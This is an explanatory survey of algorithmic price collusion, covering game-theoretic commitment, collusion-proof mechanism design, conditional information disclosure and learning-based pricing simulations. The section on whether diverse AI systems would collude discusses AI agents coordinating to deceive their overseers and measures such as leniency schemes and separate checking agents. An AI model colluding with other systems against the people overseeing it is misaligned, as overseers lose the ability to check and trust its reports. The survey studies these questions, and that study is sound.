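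This kind of disagreement can be costly. Suppose one bookseller's program threatens a price war unless its rival raises its price. Giving in would cost the rival 2 and a price war would cost it 10, so it gives in if it estimates at least a 20 per cent chance that the threat is real. The first program can commit to carrying out the threat, but does so only if it predicts that the rival will give in. If both programs estimate the chance that such a threat is real at 30 per cent, the rival gives in. If both estimate it at 10 per cent, the first program predicts a refusal and makes no threat. But if the first program assumes that the rival's estimate is 30 per cent when it is 10, it commits to the threat, the rival refuses, and a price war follows.

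The parties deploying the agents could try to prevent this by agreeing in advance on how their agents will form probabilities, for example by using whichever probabilities best fit the data both agents can see. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs would not work as well, because the threatened agent gains by understating how credible it finds the threat. But if the parties are competing sellers, an agreement on how their agents should interpret each other would be hard to distinguish from a step towards a cartel.

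Belief-free strategies avoid much of this problem. Pęski does not assume a common prior, and even two types of the same firm may hold different beliefs. Players need only agree on which types are possible. Two programs can both keep to a rigid price even if they disagree completely about how likely the other is to have high costs, because the same price war would hurt either type. Chassang and Takahashi's selective punishment has a similar advantage when doubts last only a week.

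Agents can still have difficulty agreeing on which objectives are possible. A bookseller's program might allow for every cost its rival could have, but not for the possibility that the rival has instructions to ignore other sellers' prices. Even agents that have considered every possibility must settle on the same collusive price and the same response to a price cut. If two suppliers each train programs that collude perfectly with copies of themselves, one supplier's program might still treat the other's normal price as an attempt to undercut it.

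## Can the designer of a market use the agents' private information to prevent collusion?

Private costs make a cartel harder to run, because its members have to reward each other for being honest about their costs. So far we have assumed that the rules of the market are fixed, but often somebody chooses them. For example, a library that asks two booksellers to bid for an order decides how their bids determine the seller and the price. It might be able to choose rules under which the booksellers gain nothing by colluding.

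### A contract behind the buyer's back

Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism. It takes a report, such as a bid, from each participant and determines who delivers and how much each receives. Colluders can respond with a side contract, a private agreement about what each will report and what they will pay each other afterwards. Earlier theory mostly assumed that participants could not enforce such agreements, or that the designer could prevent them at no cost. Martimort and Laffont dropped that assumption in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* (1997).

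In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998; final version 2000), the agents first learn their own types and then accept or reject the designer's mechanism. An outsider who does not know their types then proposes a side contract. If both agents accept, they tell the outsider their types, and the outsider decides what they report to the designer and what they pay each other. If either refuses, they act separately.

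The outsider represents the repeated dealings through which real collusion develops, and can enforce the side contract even though no court would. These colluders are therefore more powerful than firms that only watch each other's prices. Their only weakness is that they cannot prove their types. A seller with low costs can tell its partner that its costs are high, so the side contract must give sellers a reason to report their costs truthfully.

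### Two sellers and two possible costs

Suppose the library wants a batch of books worth $400 to it. Each bookseller can supply the batch at a cost of either $100 or $200, with equal probability and independently of the other's cost. Each seller knows only its own cost. The library asks both for their costs and buys from whichever reports the lower one, tossing a coin if they are equal. It pays $100 if both report low costs, $150 if the reports differ, and $200 if both report high costs.

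An honest low-cost seller earns nothing against a low-cost rival and $50 against a high-cost one, for an average of $25. If it claims high costs instead, it loses the sale to a low-cost rival and has an even chance of earning $100 against a high-cost one, so it still averages $25. A high-cost seller breaks even if it is honest and loses money if it claims low costs. The library pays $150 on average. It cannot pay less and still be sure of getting its books, because a low-cost seller can always earn an average of $25 by claiming high costs.

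Now suppose the sellers collude by always reporting high costs, collecting $200, and letting the cheaper one deliver. If their costs differ, the one that delivers pays the other $40, and if both have low costs, they split the profit. On average, a low-cost seller earns $55 if it is honest with its partner and $45 if it lies, while a high-cost seller earns $20 if it is honest and loses money if it lies. Together the sellers make $75 on average, as much as if each could see the other's costs, so private information alone does not protect the library from collusion.

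Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, propose making the total payment the same whatever the sellers report. Under their proposal, the library in this example always pays $150. The seller that reports the lower cost delivers the books and receives $125, and the other receives $25. The table shows each seller's profit, averaged over the coin toss when the reports are equal.

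| | Rival's cost is $100 | Rival's cost is $200 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Cost $100, honest** | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| **Cost $100, claims $200** | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| **Cost $200, honest** | 25 | −25 | 0 |
| **Cost $200, claims $100** | −25 | −75 | −50 |

A low-cost seller earns the same whether it lies or is honest, but paying whoever delivers an extra $2 would make honesty strictly better. The sellers can no longer raise their total payment, so they could gain together only by lowering the cost of delivery. The mechanism already has the cheaper seller deliver, so they can't gain by colluding.

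### Where private information holds colluders back

In that example the library and the sellers agree about who should deliver, but they disagree if the books are worth only $250 to the library. The library then does best to buy nothing when both sellers have high costs. It can pay a low-cost seller just $100, so it gains $150 three times out of four, or $112.50 on average. If it always buys, it gains $100 on average. The sellers would rather deliver every time, since the books are worth more than even the high cost.

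Che and Kim's method fixes the library's gain at $112.50 whatever happens. Together, the sellers receive $137.50 if the books arrive and pay the library $112.50 if they don't. Two high-cost sellers would rather claim a low cost and deliver, losing $62.50 instead of $112.50.

But if a side contract lets high-cost sellers sometimes deliver, low-cost sellers have a reason to pose as high-cost ones. As before, a low-cost seller must earn an average of $25 to stay honest. Each seller has low costs half the time, so keeping both sellers honest costs $25 on average. Delivering every time creates an average of $125 of value, and the library takes $112.50 of it. The remaining $12.50 is less than the $25 needed, so the sellers cannot afford the side contract.

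Che and Kim prove that this works generally when types are independent and agents care only about their average payoff. The designer can get any payoff with collusion that it could get without it. It does not need to know who organises the collusion, how the colluders divide their gains, or whether they can pass the work between themselves.

The fixed payment protects the library even if the sellers discover each other's costs after signing. Knowing the costs would let them deliver every time and share the remaining $12.50, but the library would still gain $112.50.

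Before Che and Kim's work, Martimort and Laffont had found that the designer can prevent collusion without loss to the designer when types are independent, in a more specialised model with two agents and two types. To do this, the designer needs payments that depend on which agent sent which report.

Limits on communication can rule out such payments. According to *Collusion and Delegation* (1998), these limits force the designer to use an anonymous contract, under which collusion may do some harm. An anonymous contract cannot distinguish the seller that reported the low cost from the one that reported the high cost, so the library could not pay them $125 and $25. An online marketplace where agents can freely open new accounts might have the same problem.

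### Costs that move together

Two booksellers that order from the same wholesaler probably have similar costs. Suppose their costs match 80 per cent of the time. If the sellers don't collude, the library can check their cost reports against each other, an idea that Laffont and Martimort credit to Crémer and McLean. The seller that delivers the books receives exactly the cost it reported. The library also adds a bet, in which a seller that reports high costs pays $20 if its rival reports low costs and receives $5 if its rival reports high costs too.

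An honest high-cost seller breaks even on this bet. A low-cost seller posing as a high-cost one would lose $15 on the bet on average and gain only $10 from the sale, so it stays honest and earns nothing. If the costs matched only 51 per cent of the time, the $20 penalty would have to rise to about $625.

Colluders can defeat this scheme by both claiming high costs every time, which wins both bets. Laffont and Martimort study the problem for a public good, with two agents who each place a high or low value on it. When the correlation between their valuations is weak, the agents collude as effectively as if they could show each other their valuations. The designer has to leave them some of the gains and provide less of the good. As the correlation disappears, the outcome approaches the best one for independent valuations. In that limit, agents with high valuations still keep some of the gains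 and the designer still provides less of the good, but collusion does not add to the designer's loss.

The colluders' ignorance of each other's valuations becomes useful to the designer again when those valuations almost always match. The designer can refuse to provide the good whenever the reports differ, and loses little by doing so because they rarely differ. Two agents whose valuations differ would like to hide this. But a side contract that helped them would also tempt agents with high valuations to lie to their partners, and pairs with two high valuations are much more common. The designer therefore does almost as well as it would without collusion. If the agents could prove their valuations to each other, the best collusion-proof mechanism would have to ignore much of what they report.

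With more than two agents, Che and Kim's method generally works even when types are correlated, though if there are exactly three agents, at least one must have more than two possible types. Each additional agent multiplies the number of payments the designer can adjust, but only adds to the number of conditions those payments must meet. With two agents who each have two possible types, there are 8 payments and 12 conditions. Adding a third agent with three possible types raises these to 36 payments and 29 conditions.

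Sometimes only some of the agents collude, possibly at the expense of the others. If types are independent, the designer can often prevent this by identifying just two members of any group that might collude and making them bear the risk of the payments to everyone else. Che and Kim leave open whether this is possible when types are correlated.

### What can still go wrong for the designer

These results assume that agents sign up before they can collude. When the library pays a fixed $150, two high-cost sellers together lose $50. Each signs up only because it does not know that the other also has high costs. If they could compare costs first, neither would sign up, and the library would get no books a quarter of the time.

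*Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (2006) finds that a designer can often overcome even this. The designer can do so if one bidder is outside the ring, if there are several rings, or if the best outcome without collusion already includes a substantial chance of no sale. The last condition holds for the library that values the books at $250. It can offer $100 to anyone who will deliver, which gives the sellers no reason to collude, regardless of when they talk.

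The method also shifts all the risk to the sellers. A high-cost seller that has to deliver for $125 loses $75, and in the second version the sellers might owe the library money even if they sold nothing. Che and Kim acknowledge that agents who dislike risk or are short of cash would need compensation, or might be unable to take part.

Finally, everyone must agree on the probabilities. A high-cost seller that thinks its rival has only a 40 per cent chance of having low costs expects to lose $5 from the $150 mechanism, and won't sign. Che and Kim say their assumption of common knowledge is demanding, and expect that preventing collusion would be costly without it. Uncertainty about the agents' beliefs can therefore hinder the designer as well as the colluders.

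### Agents that can prove what they want

The truth-telling constraint would disappear if agents could prove their types to each other. People can sometimes do this by opening their accounts, but disclosure can be dangerous. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong. The inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, which the other country could then attack, so the strong country refuses the inspection and war can follow.

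Their solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each agent submits a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other agents' devices before it reveals or does anything. In the simplest version, if all the devices are identical, they reveal their owners' types to each other and carry out the agreed plan. If one differs, the others reveal nothing to it and punish it.

Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that such agents can reach any feasible outcome that gives each type at least as much as it could get while the others punish it. An earlier theorem by Forges, for agents that could make conditional commitments but not prove their types, also required that no agent could gain by lying. Di Giovanni and Clifton don't need that condition because their agents can withhold their types but cannot misstate them, and withholding triggers the punishment.

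The theorem describes ideal cooperation, but it applies equally to collusion because it doesn't depend on the payoffs of a customer outside the game. In the example with $250 books, sellers with these devices would not need $25 to keep each other honest, so they could deliver every time and share the $12.50. The library would still get its fixed gain if the sellers had already signed. If they could use the devices before signing, two high-cost sellers would refuse to sign.

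Requiring identical devices would rule out most programs from different suppliers. Di Giovanni and Clifton therefore also construct a program that simulates the others and cooperates if they would cooperate with it. To stop the simulations from going on forever, it cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. This makes it slightly exploitable. At a probability of 1 per cent, an agent could gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game by deviating.

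Besides being able to read each other's code, these agents must be sure that the code they see is the code that will run, and that reading it doesn't expose private information too early. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest having copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything it shouldn't. They also assume a common prior and a trusted source of randomness.

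In 2023 they wrote that AI systems lacked these abilities, and that agents trained separately might not understand each other's commitments. Language-model agents could easily exchange their written instructions, but a copy does not prove that an agent has been given those instructions or will follow them.

### Whether diverse AI systems would collude

Eric Drexler, who has written about using very capable AI systems safely, argues that a group of such systems need not collude against the people using it. Developers can give the systems different objectives, training and information, limit their communication, and have some check the work of others. Many systems with little reason to trust each other would then have to cooperate to deceive the overseers, and one honest report could expose the plan.

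Others reply that collusion is ordinary cooperation that the overseer dislikes. Developers train agents to divide up large tasks, share information and rely on each other, and agents can use the same skills to carry out a plan that nobody wanted. On this view, it is hard to remove agents' ability to collude without also removing their ability to work together, even if the agents are different systems.

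The theory of side contracts supports part of each argument. Systems from different developers would find it harder to verify each other's objectives, which can make a side contract unaffordable. But the two booksellers under the library's original rules still colluded perfectly, even though their costs were private and they had no way to prove them. Diversity among the agents prevents collusion more reliably when the designer has also limited what they could gain by colluding.

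### Rewarding the first to confess

A designer can also give colluders a reason to doubt each other, for example through a leniency programme, under which the first cartel member to confess escapes punishment. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites the European truck cartel, in which MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel, while other members paid €2.93 billion in total.

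To see the effect on beliefs, suppose two colluding booksellers have a discount factor of 0.9 and the payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so continued collusion is worth 30 to each and competition 10. If either reports the other, they compete from then on, and the one reported pays a fine of 100. The first to report escapes the fine, and if both report, each is equally likely to be first. Let r be the probability that the rival reports now, and assume that if it doesn't report now, it never will. Staying silent is then worth 30 − 120r and reporting is worth 10 − 50r. Silence is better only if r is below 2/7, so each bookseller must be at least 71 per cent confident that the other will stay silent. If the first to report also had to pay the fine, neither would ever gain by reporting.

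Idowu and colleagues propose similar rules for AI agents. The first agent to abandon a collusive pattern and hand over its logs would escape penalties, and agents that reported later would receive less leniency. Platforms could also add agents whose objective is to expose collusion. Idowu and colleagues expect leniency to work particularly well against tacit collusion, because each agent would continually have to account for the risk that its partner might report it. That seems optimistic for agents that never made an agreement, because they may have nothing to report beyond prices that the platform can already see, and the risk of being reported cannot create distrust in a program that holds no beliefs about its rival.

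## Do learning algorithms with no model of their rivals' objectives still reach collusive prices?

Doubt about a rival's objective can stop two patient firms from colluding, but most simulations of algorithmic pricing use programs that don't model their rivals, so this doubt doesn't arise. In many of them, the programs still end up charging high prices. Whether those prices would last if the programs had more information depends on how the programs reached them.

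### How Q-learning sets a price

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. In a pricing game, the state is usually the pair of prices the two firms charged last period, and the action is the price the program charges now. Each cell contains a Q-value, which estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and choosing the best prices afterwards. If each bookseller can charge only a high or a low price, there are four states and two actions, so the table has eight cells.

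Every week, the program does the following.

1. It finds the row for last week's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest Q-value in that row. With some probability it explores, meaning that it picks a price at random, because it can improve its estimate for a price only by trying it.
3. It observes its profit π and this week's pair of prices, which is the new state s′.
4. It updates the cell it has just used, for state s and action a, and leaves all the others alone:

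new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × the highest Q-value in row s′).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and δ is the discount factor.

Suppose that α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, and that both booksellers charged the high price last week. One program tries the low price, which has a Q-value of 50 in this state. It earns 4, the most it can earn in a week. But its rival has usually responded to low prices with low prices, so the highest Q-value in the row for the new state is only 40. The updated value is 0.85 × 50 + 0.15 × (4 + 0.95 × 40) = 48.8. The Q-value of undercutting has fallen, although the update doesn't take into account whether the rival was retaliating, raising cash or exploring.

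A single Q-learning program that explores enough will eventually find the best strategy in an environment whose rules stay the same. This guarantee doesn't extend to two programs that learn at once, because each keeps changing the other's environment.

### The experiment that started the debate

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market for similar but not identical products. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the prices both had charged in the last period, so its Q-table had 225 states and 3,375 cells. The unit cost was 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price was about 1.92.

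The programs explored less as time passed. At the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, a program chose its price at random 67 per cent of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 2 per cent of the time after a million. A session normally ended once neither program had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods. Reaching that point took 850,000 periods on average for settings in the middle of the range.

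The measure of collusion is the profit gain, which is 0 per cent at the competitive benchmark and 100 per cent if the firms earn as much as a monopolist. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with 1,000 sessions for each, the average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent. Profit gains were smaller but still substantial with three or four firms, and the programs also colluded when costs or demand differed between firms.

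When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. They read this as punishment, and two further tests supported them. Programs without memory, which cannot react to a price cut, made only modest profit gains. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the profit gain to 16 per cent, as one would expect if future losses were what deterred undercutting. (It rose slightly at even lower discount factors, which they attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.)

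### Whether undercutting pays

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market. Prices again ended about two thirds of the way from the competitive benchmark to the monopoly price. Forcing one program to cut its price for one period again led its rival to cut too, and the forced cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs.

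They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival lowered its price, much as it had after a cut, and both prices then returned to normal. A strategy that punishes every departure from the agreed price could produce this pattern, but the return to normal has a simpler explanation. Once learning stops, last period's prices completely determine this period's, so each of the 225 states always leads to the same next state. In 914 pairs, every state eventually led to the same price or repeating cycle of prices. Prices in those pairs would return to normal after any disturbance, so the return is not evidence of a strategy designed to deter cheating.

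A better test is whether a program could earn more by playing differently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held one program's strategy fixed and calculated the most profitable way to play against it, taking its reactions into account. Playing that way raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best response, and only one pair had two such programs. Prices stayed high because the programs did not try the more profitable strategies.

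This seems to contradict the earlier experiment. Calvano and colleagues reported that both programs played best responses at their usual prices in about half of the sessions, and that programs lost only 0.2 per cent on average by not doing so. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier calculation tested one changed price followed by a return to the program's usual strategy. A single price cut can lose money even when a longer plan would be profitable, because the longer plan also changes what the program does after its rival reacts. If they are right, fewer sessions reached a true equilibrium than the reported half.

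Incomplete training may account for part of the difference. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso normally stopped training after two million periods, whether or not the strategies had settled. When they trained five pairs using the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent, down from 17.5, though five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

### Reaching high prices faster

850,000 periods is almost a century if programs change prices every hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reduced this to 50,000 periods, or about six years, with a newer method, soft actor-critic. One neural network chooses prices while another estimates their value. Each observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices, whereas in Q-learning it updates only one cell of a table. The programs explore more where they are less certain.

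Frick's programs maximise average profit instead of discounted profit. With half-hourly price changes, even a discount factor of 0.99 per period would make profit a year away practically worthless, since a year has 17,520 periods and 0.99¹⁷⁵²⁰ is about 10⁻⁷⁷.

Over 100 runs, the mean profit gain was about 30 per cent, well below that of the Q-learning programs. Frick then forced each program to make the most profitable one-period price cut and measured the change in its undiscounted profit over 100 periods. The cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of tests, typically because the rival punished it for one period and the two programs then matched each other's prices as prices rose back. When the cut raised profit, it usually did so by only hundredths of a per cent.

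The 36 per cent figure does not directly measure learned punishment, because undercutting at competitive prices is unprofitable even if nobody retaliates. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, the cut was unprofitable in 41 per cent of tests. The evidence for punishment is therefore the combination of this test, the high prices and the rival's response. Frick also repeated the cuts for five periods, and 83 per cent of those that had been unprofitable remained so. He did not search for the best possible plan, and it was such a search that revealed the larger gains against Q-learning programs.

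Another modern method, proximal policy optimisation, reached profit gains above 80 per cent in about 5,000 periods. It did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did, so algorithms can converge quickly on high prices without learning to punish.

### Estimates that move together

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found that high prices can arise among programs that cannot punish each other. Their Q-learning programs have no memory of past prices, so each keeps only one estimate per action. The programs also never stop exploring.

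For example, suppose two booksellers play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. If only one undercuts, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Their pricing programs ignore future payoffs and have a learning rate of one half, so each new estimate is the average of the old one and the latest payoff. Both programs start with estimates of 3 for the high price and 2.9 for the low price. In week 1, program A happens to try the low price. The table shows the estimates after each week, assuming neither program explores again.

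| Week | A charges | B charges | A's estimates (high, low) | B's estimates (high, low) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Low | High | 3.00, 3.45 | 1.50, 2.90 |
| 2 | Low | Low | 3.00, 2.23 | 1.50, 1.95 |
| 3 | High | Low | 1.50, 2.23 | 1.50, 2.98 |
| 4 | Low | Low | 1.50, 1.61 | 1.50, 1.99 |
| 5 | Low | Low | 1.50, 1.31 | 1.50, 1.49 |
| 6 | High | High | 2.25, 1.31 | 2.25, 1.49 |

When both programs charge the low price, each earns only 1 and lowers its estimate for that price. Neither updates its estimate for the high price, because neither is charging it. By the end of week 5, both have a lower estimate for the low price than for the high price, so they return to the high price together. They stay there until further experiments raise the estimate for the low price above the estimate for the high price again.

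In what Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling, the programs explore independently, but their estimates become correlated because each program's payoff depends on both prices. The programs then fall into a cycle in which they cooperate most of the time.

The effect disappears if a program updates its estimates for both prices at the same speed. In this game the low price earns 1 more than the high price, whatever the rival charges. If the program updates both estimates every week, the gap between them approaches 1 and the program settles on the low price. To update both, it must know what the price it didn't charge would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza show that an auction designer can prevent coupling by giving bidders enough of this kind of feedback.

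Privately known payoffs can disrupt cooperation even between these programs, which have no model of each other's objectives. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) adds random shocks to the payoffs of similar programs. If each program receives its own shocks, their estimates drift apart, which makes it harder for them to return to cooperation at the same time.

### Programs that see only their own profits

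The programs in *The Illusion of Collusion* are given no information about the game or their rival. They use bandit algorithms, which compare the average past profits of the available actions and do not plan for future rounds.

What matters is how often the two programs choose the same price in the same week. Let h be the proportion of a program's high-price weeks in which its rival also charges the high price, and l the proportion of its low-price weeks in which its rival also charges the low price. With the usual payoffs, the program earns 3h on average at the high price and l + 4(1 − l) = 4 − 3l at the low price. The high price therefore looks better if

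h + l > 4/3.

If the rival's choices are independent of the program's own, h + l equals 1 and the low price looks better. When the programs always match, h + l equals 2, and neither program ever gets data on what it would earn by undercutting alone, so the high price looks better.

Two identical deterministic programs with the same starting point always choose the same price. A common example is the upper confidence bound method, which favours actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. *The Illusion of Collusion* proves that symmetric deterministic programs always end up at the high price. A broad class of programs that keep making some choices at random does not collude in the long run, because independent experiments reveal the gain from undercutting. If the randomness fades, the outcome depends on what happened early on, so the same pair may collude in one run and compete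 in another.

Bandit programs with constant exploration compete in the long run here, but Q-learning programs with constant exploration can cooperate in Banchio and Mantegazza's model. This is probably because the two kinds of program update their estimates differently. The bandit programs average over their entire history, so each new week changes their estimates less. The Q-learning programs always give the latest week the same weight, so their estimates keep swinging.

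A program that never stops exploring loses money because it keeps charging prices it has learned are less profitable. A firm that cared only about how well a program performed on its own would prefer one that explores less over time or a deterministic one, and these are the types that may collude. Adding a little randomness, for example to break ties, may not be enough to prevent collusion.

### High prices without threats

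In these simulations, at least one program could usually earn more by playing differently. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove that high prices can arise without threats and without a program that fails to maximise profit. In their model, one seller first adopts a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as any single fixed price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The second seller then looks for a profitable way to price against it.

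Suppose that books cost nothing to supply, and that one customer a week will pay up to $100 and buys from the cheaper seller. The second seller draws its price at random each week from between $36.80 and $100. The probability that the price is at least p is 36.8/p for any p in that range, so there is a 36.8 per cent chance that it is exactly $100.

The first seller can then earn about $36.80 a week on average at any price in this range, because the lower chance of a sale offsets the higher price. A slight change to the probabilities makes a price just below $100 its best choice, and a no-regret algorithm will learn to charge it. The second seller makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and also earns about $36.80 a week on average. Together they earn about $74 a week from a customer who would pay almost nothing under competition. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both sellers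 get some constant share of the monopoly revenue. The proven share is small, but their numerical results suggest that the sellers together get at least 74 per cent.

The second seller cannot be making threats, since its prices don't depend on what the first seller charges. It also has little reason to undercut consistently, because if it always charged $90, the first seller would learn to charge $89. If the first seller uses a stricter type of no-regret algorithm, called no-swap-regret, there is some fixed distribution of prices for the second seller that puts the two sellers' algorithms in equilibrium, meaning neither seller could gain by switching to any other algorithm. The second seller can find a profitable distribution by trying several and comparing the profits, without knowing anything about its rival's objective.

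The model makes some strong assumptions. Customers buy the same amount at any price up to the maximum, and the first seller must keep its algorithm while the second adapts to it.

### Programs that cannot collude

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, identify a large class of programs, called domination-avoiding, that compete rather than collude. One price is empirically dominated by another if the other would have earned more in nearly every past period. With enough experience, a domination-avoiding program almost never charges a dominated price.

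The proof repeatedly eliminates prices that are too high. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the highest allowed price was 1.97, and the best response to a rival charging 1.97 is about 1.68. Any price above 1.68 therefore earns less than 1.68 does, whatever the rival charges, so both programs eventually stop using those prices. Once neither program charges more than 1.68, the best response to the highest remaining price is about 1.56, so prices above 1.56 are eliminated too. The limit continues to fall through 1.51 and 1.49 towards the competitive benchmark of 1.47. A similar argument eliminates prices that are too low.

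Nisan and Zerah prove that two domination-avoiding programs end up within two price steps of the benchmark almost all the time. With the original experiment's 15 prices, two steps is about 0.08. The result holds even if the programs remember past prices.

The class includes many standard learning methods, but some no-regret algorithms fall outside it, and Nisan and Zerah prove that these can sustain arbitrarily high prices. In their example, costs are zero, customers always buy from one of the two sellers, and the competitive benchmark is a price of 2, at which each seller earns 1. Both sellers charge 10 in about 99 per cent of periods and 1,000 in the rest, always switching together, and each earns about 9.90 on average. A seller that always charged 8 would make most of the sales but earn only about 7.1. One that always charged 993 would sell almost nothing when its rival charged 10 and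 a great deal when its rival charged 1,000, earning about 9.82 on average. No fixed price earns more than 9.90, so neither seller has any regret.

The sellers would see their mistake if they separately examined the periods in which they charged 10. In those periods they earned 5 each, while a price of 8 would have earned about 7. Algorithms that minimise internal regret make this comparison for every price they use, so they are domination-avoiding and compete. The example shows only that some no-regret algorithms can collude. Two standard ones, multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader, converged to the benchmark when Nisan and Zerah simulated them.

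Nisan and Zerah explain that the theorem need not hold for Q-learning programs because they look ahead. They may give up profit now to avoid a price war later, which a domination-avoiding program cannot do. Programs that ignore the future, as those in the table above did, can also be exceptions. Two matching bandit programs can charge the high price forever, although the low price would have earned each of them more every week. They fail to avoid the dominated price because they don't observe what the other price would have earned.

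The theorem also requires both sellers' algorithms to be domination-avoiding. No-swap-regret algorithms are domination-avoiding, but in the model of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, one of them ends up charging high prices against the second seller. A regulator that approved one seller's algorithm because of this theorem would still have to check the other's.

### Whether firms would choose these programs

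Firms select and adjust their software, so a firm might replace a program that earns less profit than it could. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) models this choice as a separate game between two designers. Each designer sets the learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor of a Q-learning program, choosing among 1,000 combinations. The programs then compete for 40,000 rounds, and each designer wants the highest average profit.

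The designers' game has a single equilibrium, in which both choose the same settings and prices are only slightly above the competitive level. Highly collusive outcomes require the two programs to have different settings, and at least one designer could gain by changing its own. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that this kind of collusion requires designers to coordinate, which would make it closer to an ordinary cartel.

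Compte gets a more worrying result from a different adjustment, in which each firm can add a fixed bonus to its program's estimate of the value of cooperating. Each firm chooses the bonus that earns it the most, and a bonus may pay off because it helps both programs escape long periods of mutual defection. Compte finds that the equilibrium bonuses can strongly favour collusion and restore most of the cooperation that private shocks would otherwise destroy.

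Both papers assume that firms choose their settings separately but reach opposite conclusions about whether collusion results. Carissimo and colleagues keep exploration constant and count the profits lost while the programs learn, whereas Calvano and colleagues let exploration fade and judge only the final strategies. How well competition survives may therefore depend on which settings firms can change and how long they will wait for profits.

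### Ignorance instead of common knowledge

Programs can reach both high and competitive prices without any knowledge of their rivals' objectives, so neither outcome requires common knowledge of objectives. In standard game theory, each round of eliminating dominated prices requires another level of belief, because a firm must expect its rival to have completed the previous round. Programs that avoid dominated prices go through the same rounds by accumulating experience over time, so they don't need beliefs about their rivals' beliefs.

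In many of these simulations, ignorance even helps to keep prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that their pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each agent correctly predicts what happens at the usual prices but has never tried the alternatives that would reveal its mistakes about other prices. A program that knew its rival's strategy would usually abandon the high price. The bandit programs would need to know only their own payoffs to do so. None of these programs would need to know its rival's objective.

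That knowledge would not necessarily lower prices permanently. Two informed firms with a discount factor of 0.95 are patient enough to collude using grim trigger or the more forgiving selective punishment. If a high price had survived only because nobody had tested it, they could replace it with one that each had good reason to keep. To do so, they would need the beliefs about each other that the learning programs did without.

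## Does learned collusion survive a partner with other objectives or other information?

The simulations in the previous section mostly test programs against the partner they trained with. A bookseller that buys pricing software would more likely get a program that its supplier had already trained, perhaps against a copy of itself. That program would compete against a different supplier's program from its first day in the market. To test whether collusion would last, researchers can train programs in pairs and then match each one with a program from another pair.

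The new partner could have a different objective, such as making money at a lower unit cost, or different information, such as a demand forecast. It could also have the same objective and information but have learned different habits.

### Pairing programs with strangers

In an early test of this kind, Eschenbaum and Zahn (*Robust Algorithmic Collusion*) took reinforcement-learning agents that had learned to collude and tested them in a separate environment. Collusion consistently broke down, and prices tended to fall to the competitive benchmark. When the agents kept learning, with or without exploring, they colluded again, but only in the environment they were learning in. The same happened when they learned in one environment after another.

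Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, meaning that a program has learned details of its training that don't carry over to new situations. In a pricing game, those details include how the partner sets prices. Suppose two booksellers' programs each choose between a high and a low price, based only on last week's prices. One plays tit-for-tat. The other plays Pavlov, which charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last week and the low price otherwise.

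If two Pavlov programs compete and one cuts its price by accident, both charge the low price the following week and then return to the high price. The table shows what happens if a tit-for-tat program makes the same mistake against a Pavlov program.

| Week | Tit-for-tat charges | Pavlov charges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Low (by accident) | High |
| 2 | High | Low |
| 3 | Low | Low |
| 4 | Low | High |

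Week 4 repeats week 1, so the cycle continues and the two programs never charge the high price together again. With the usual payoffs, each earns an average of 1.67 a week instead of 3. Both programs have profit as their objective, and neither has private information. Collusion fails only because they recover from a mistake in different ways.

Programs with 15 prices and 225 states can mismatch in many more ways. Two programs from different training runs may have settled on different high prices, so each starts in a state that would have arisen with its old partner only if that partner had changed its price. Most of the programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested lowered their prices even after a rival raised its price, so pairing a program that had settled on 1.7 with one that had settled on 1.8 could easily push both prices down.

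Further learning can restore coordination. Calvano and colleagues rematched their programs, and according to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the new pairs coordinated again only after tens of thousands of periods. That is fast compared with the original training, but by then the programs are setting real prices, so their owners lose profit while they learn. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) puts the recovery in earlier studies at roughly 40,000 rounds, which would take about four and a half years if the programs change prices every hour, or about four weeks if they change them every minute.

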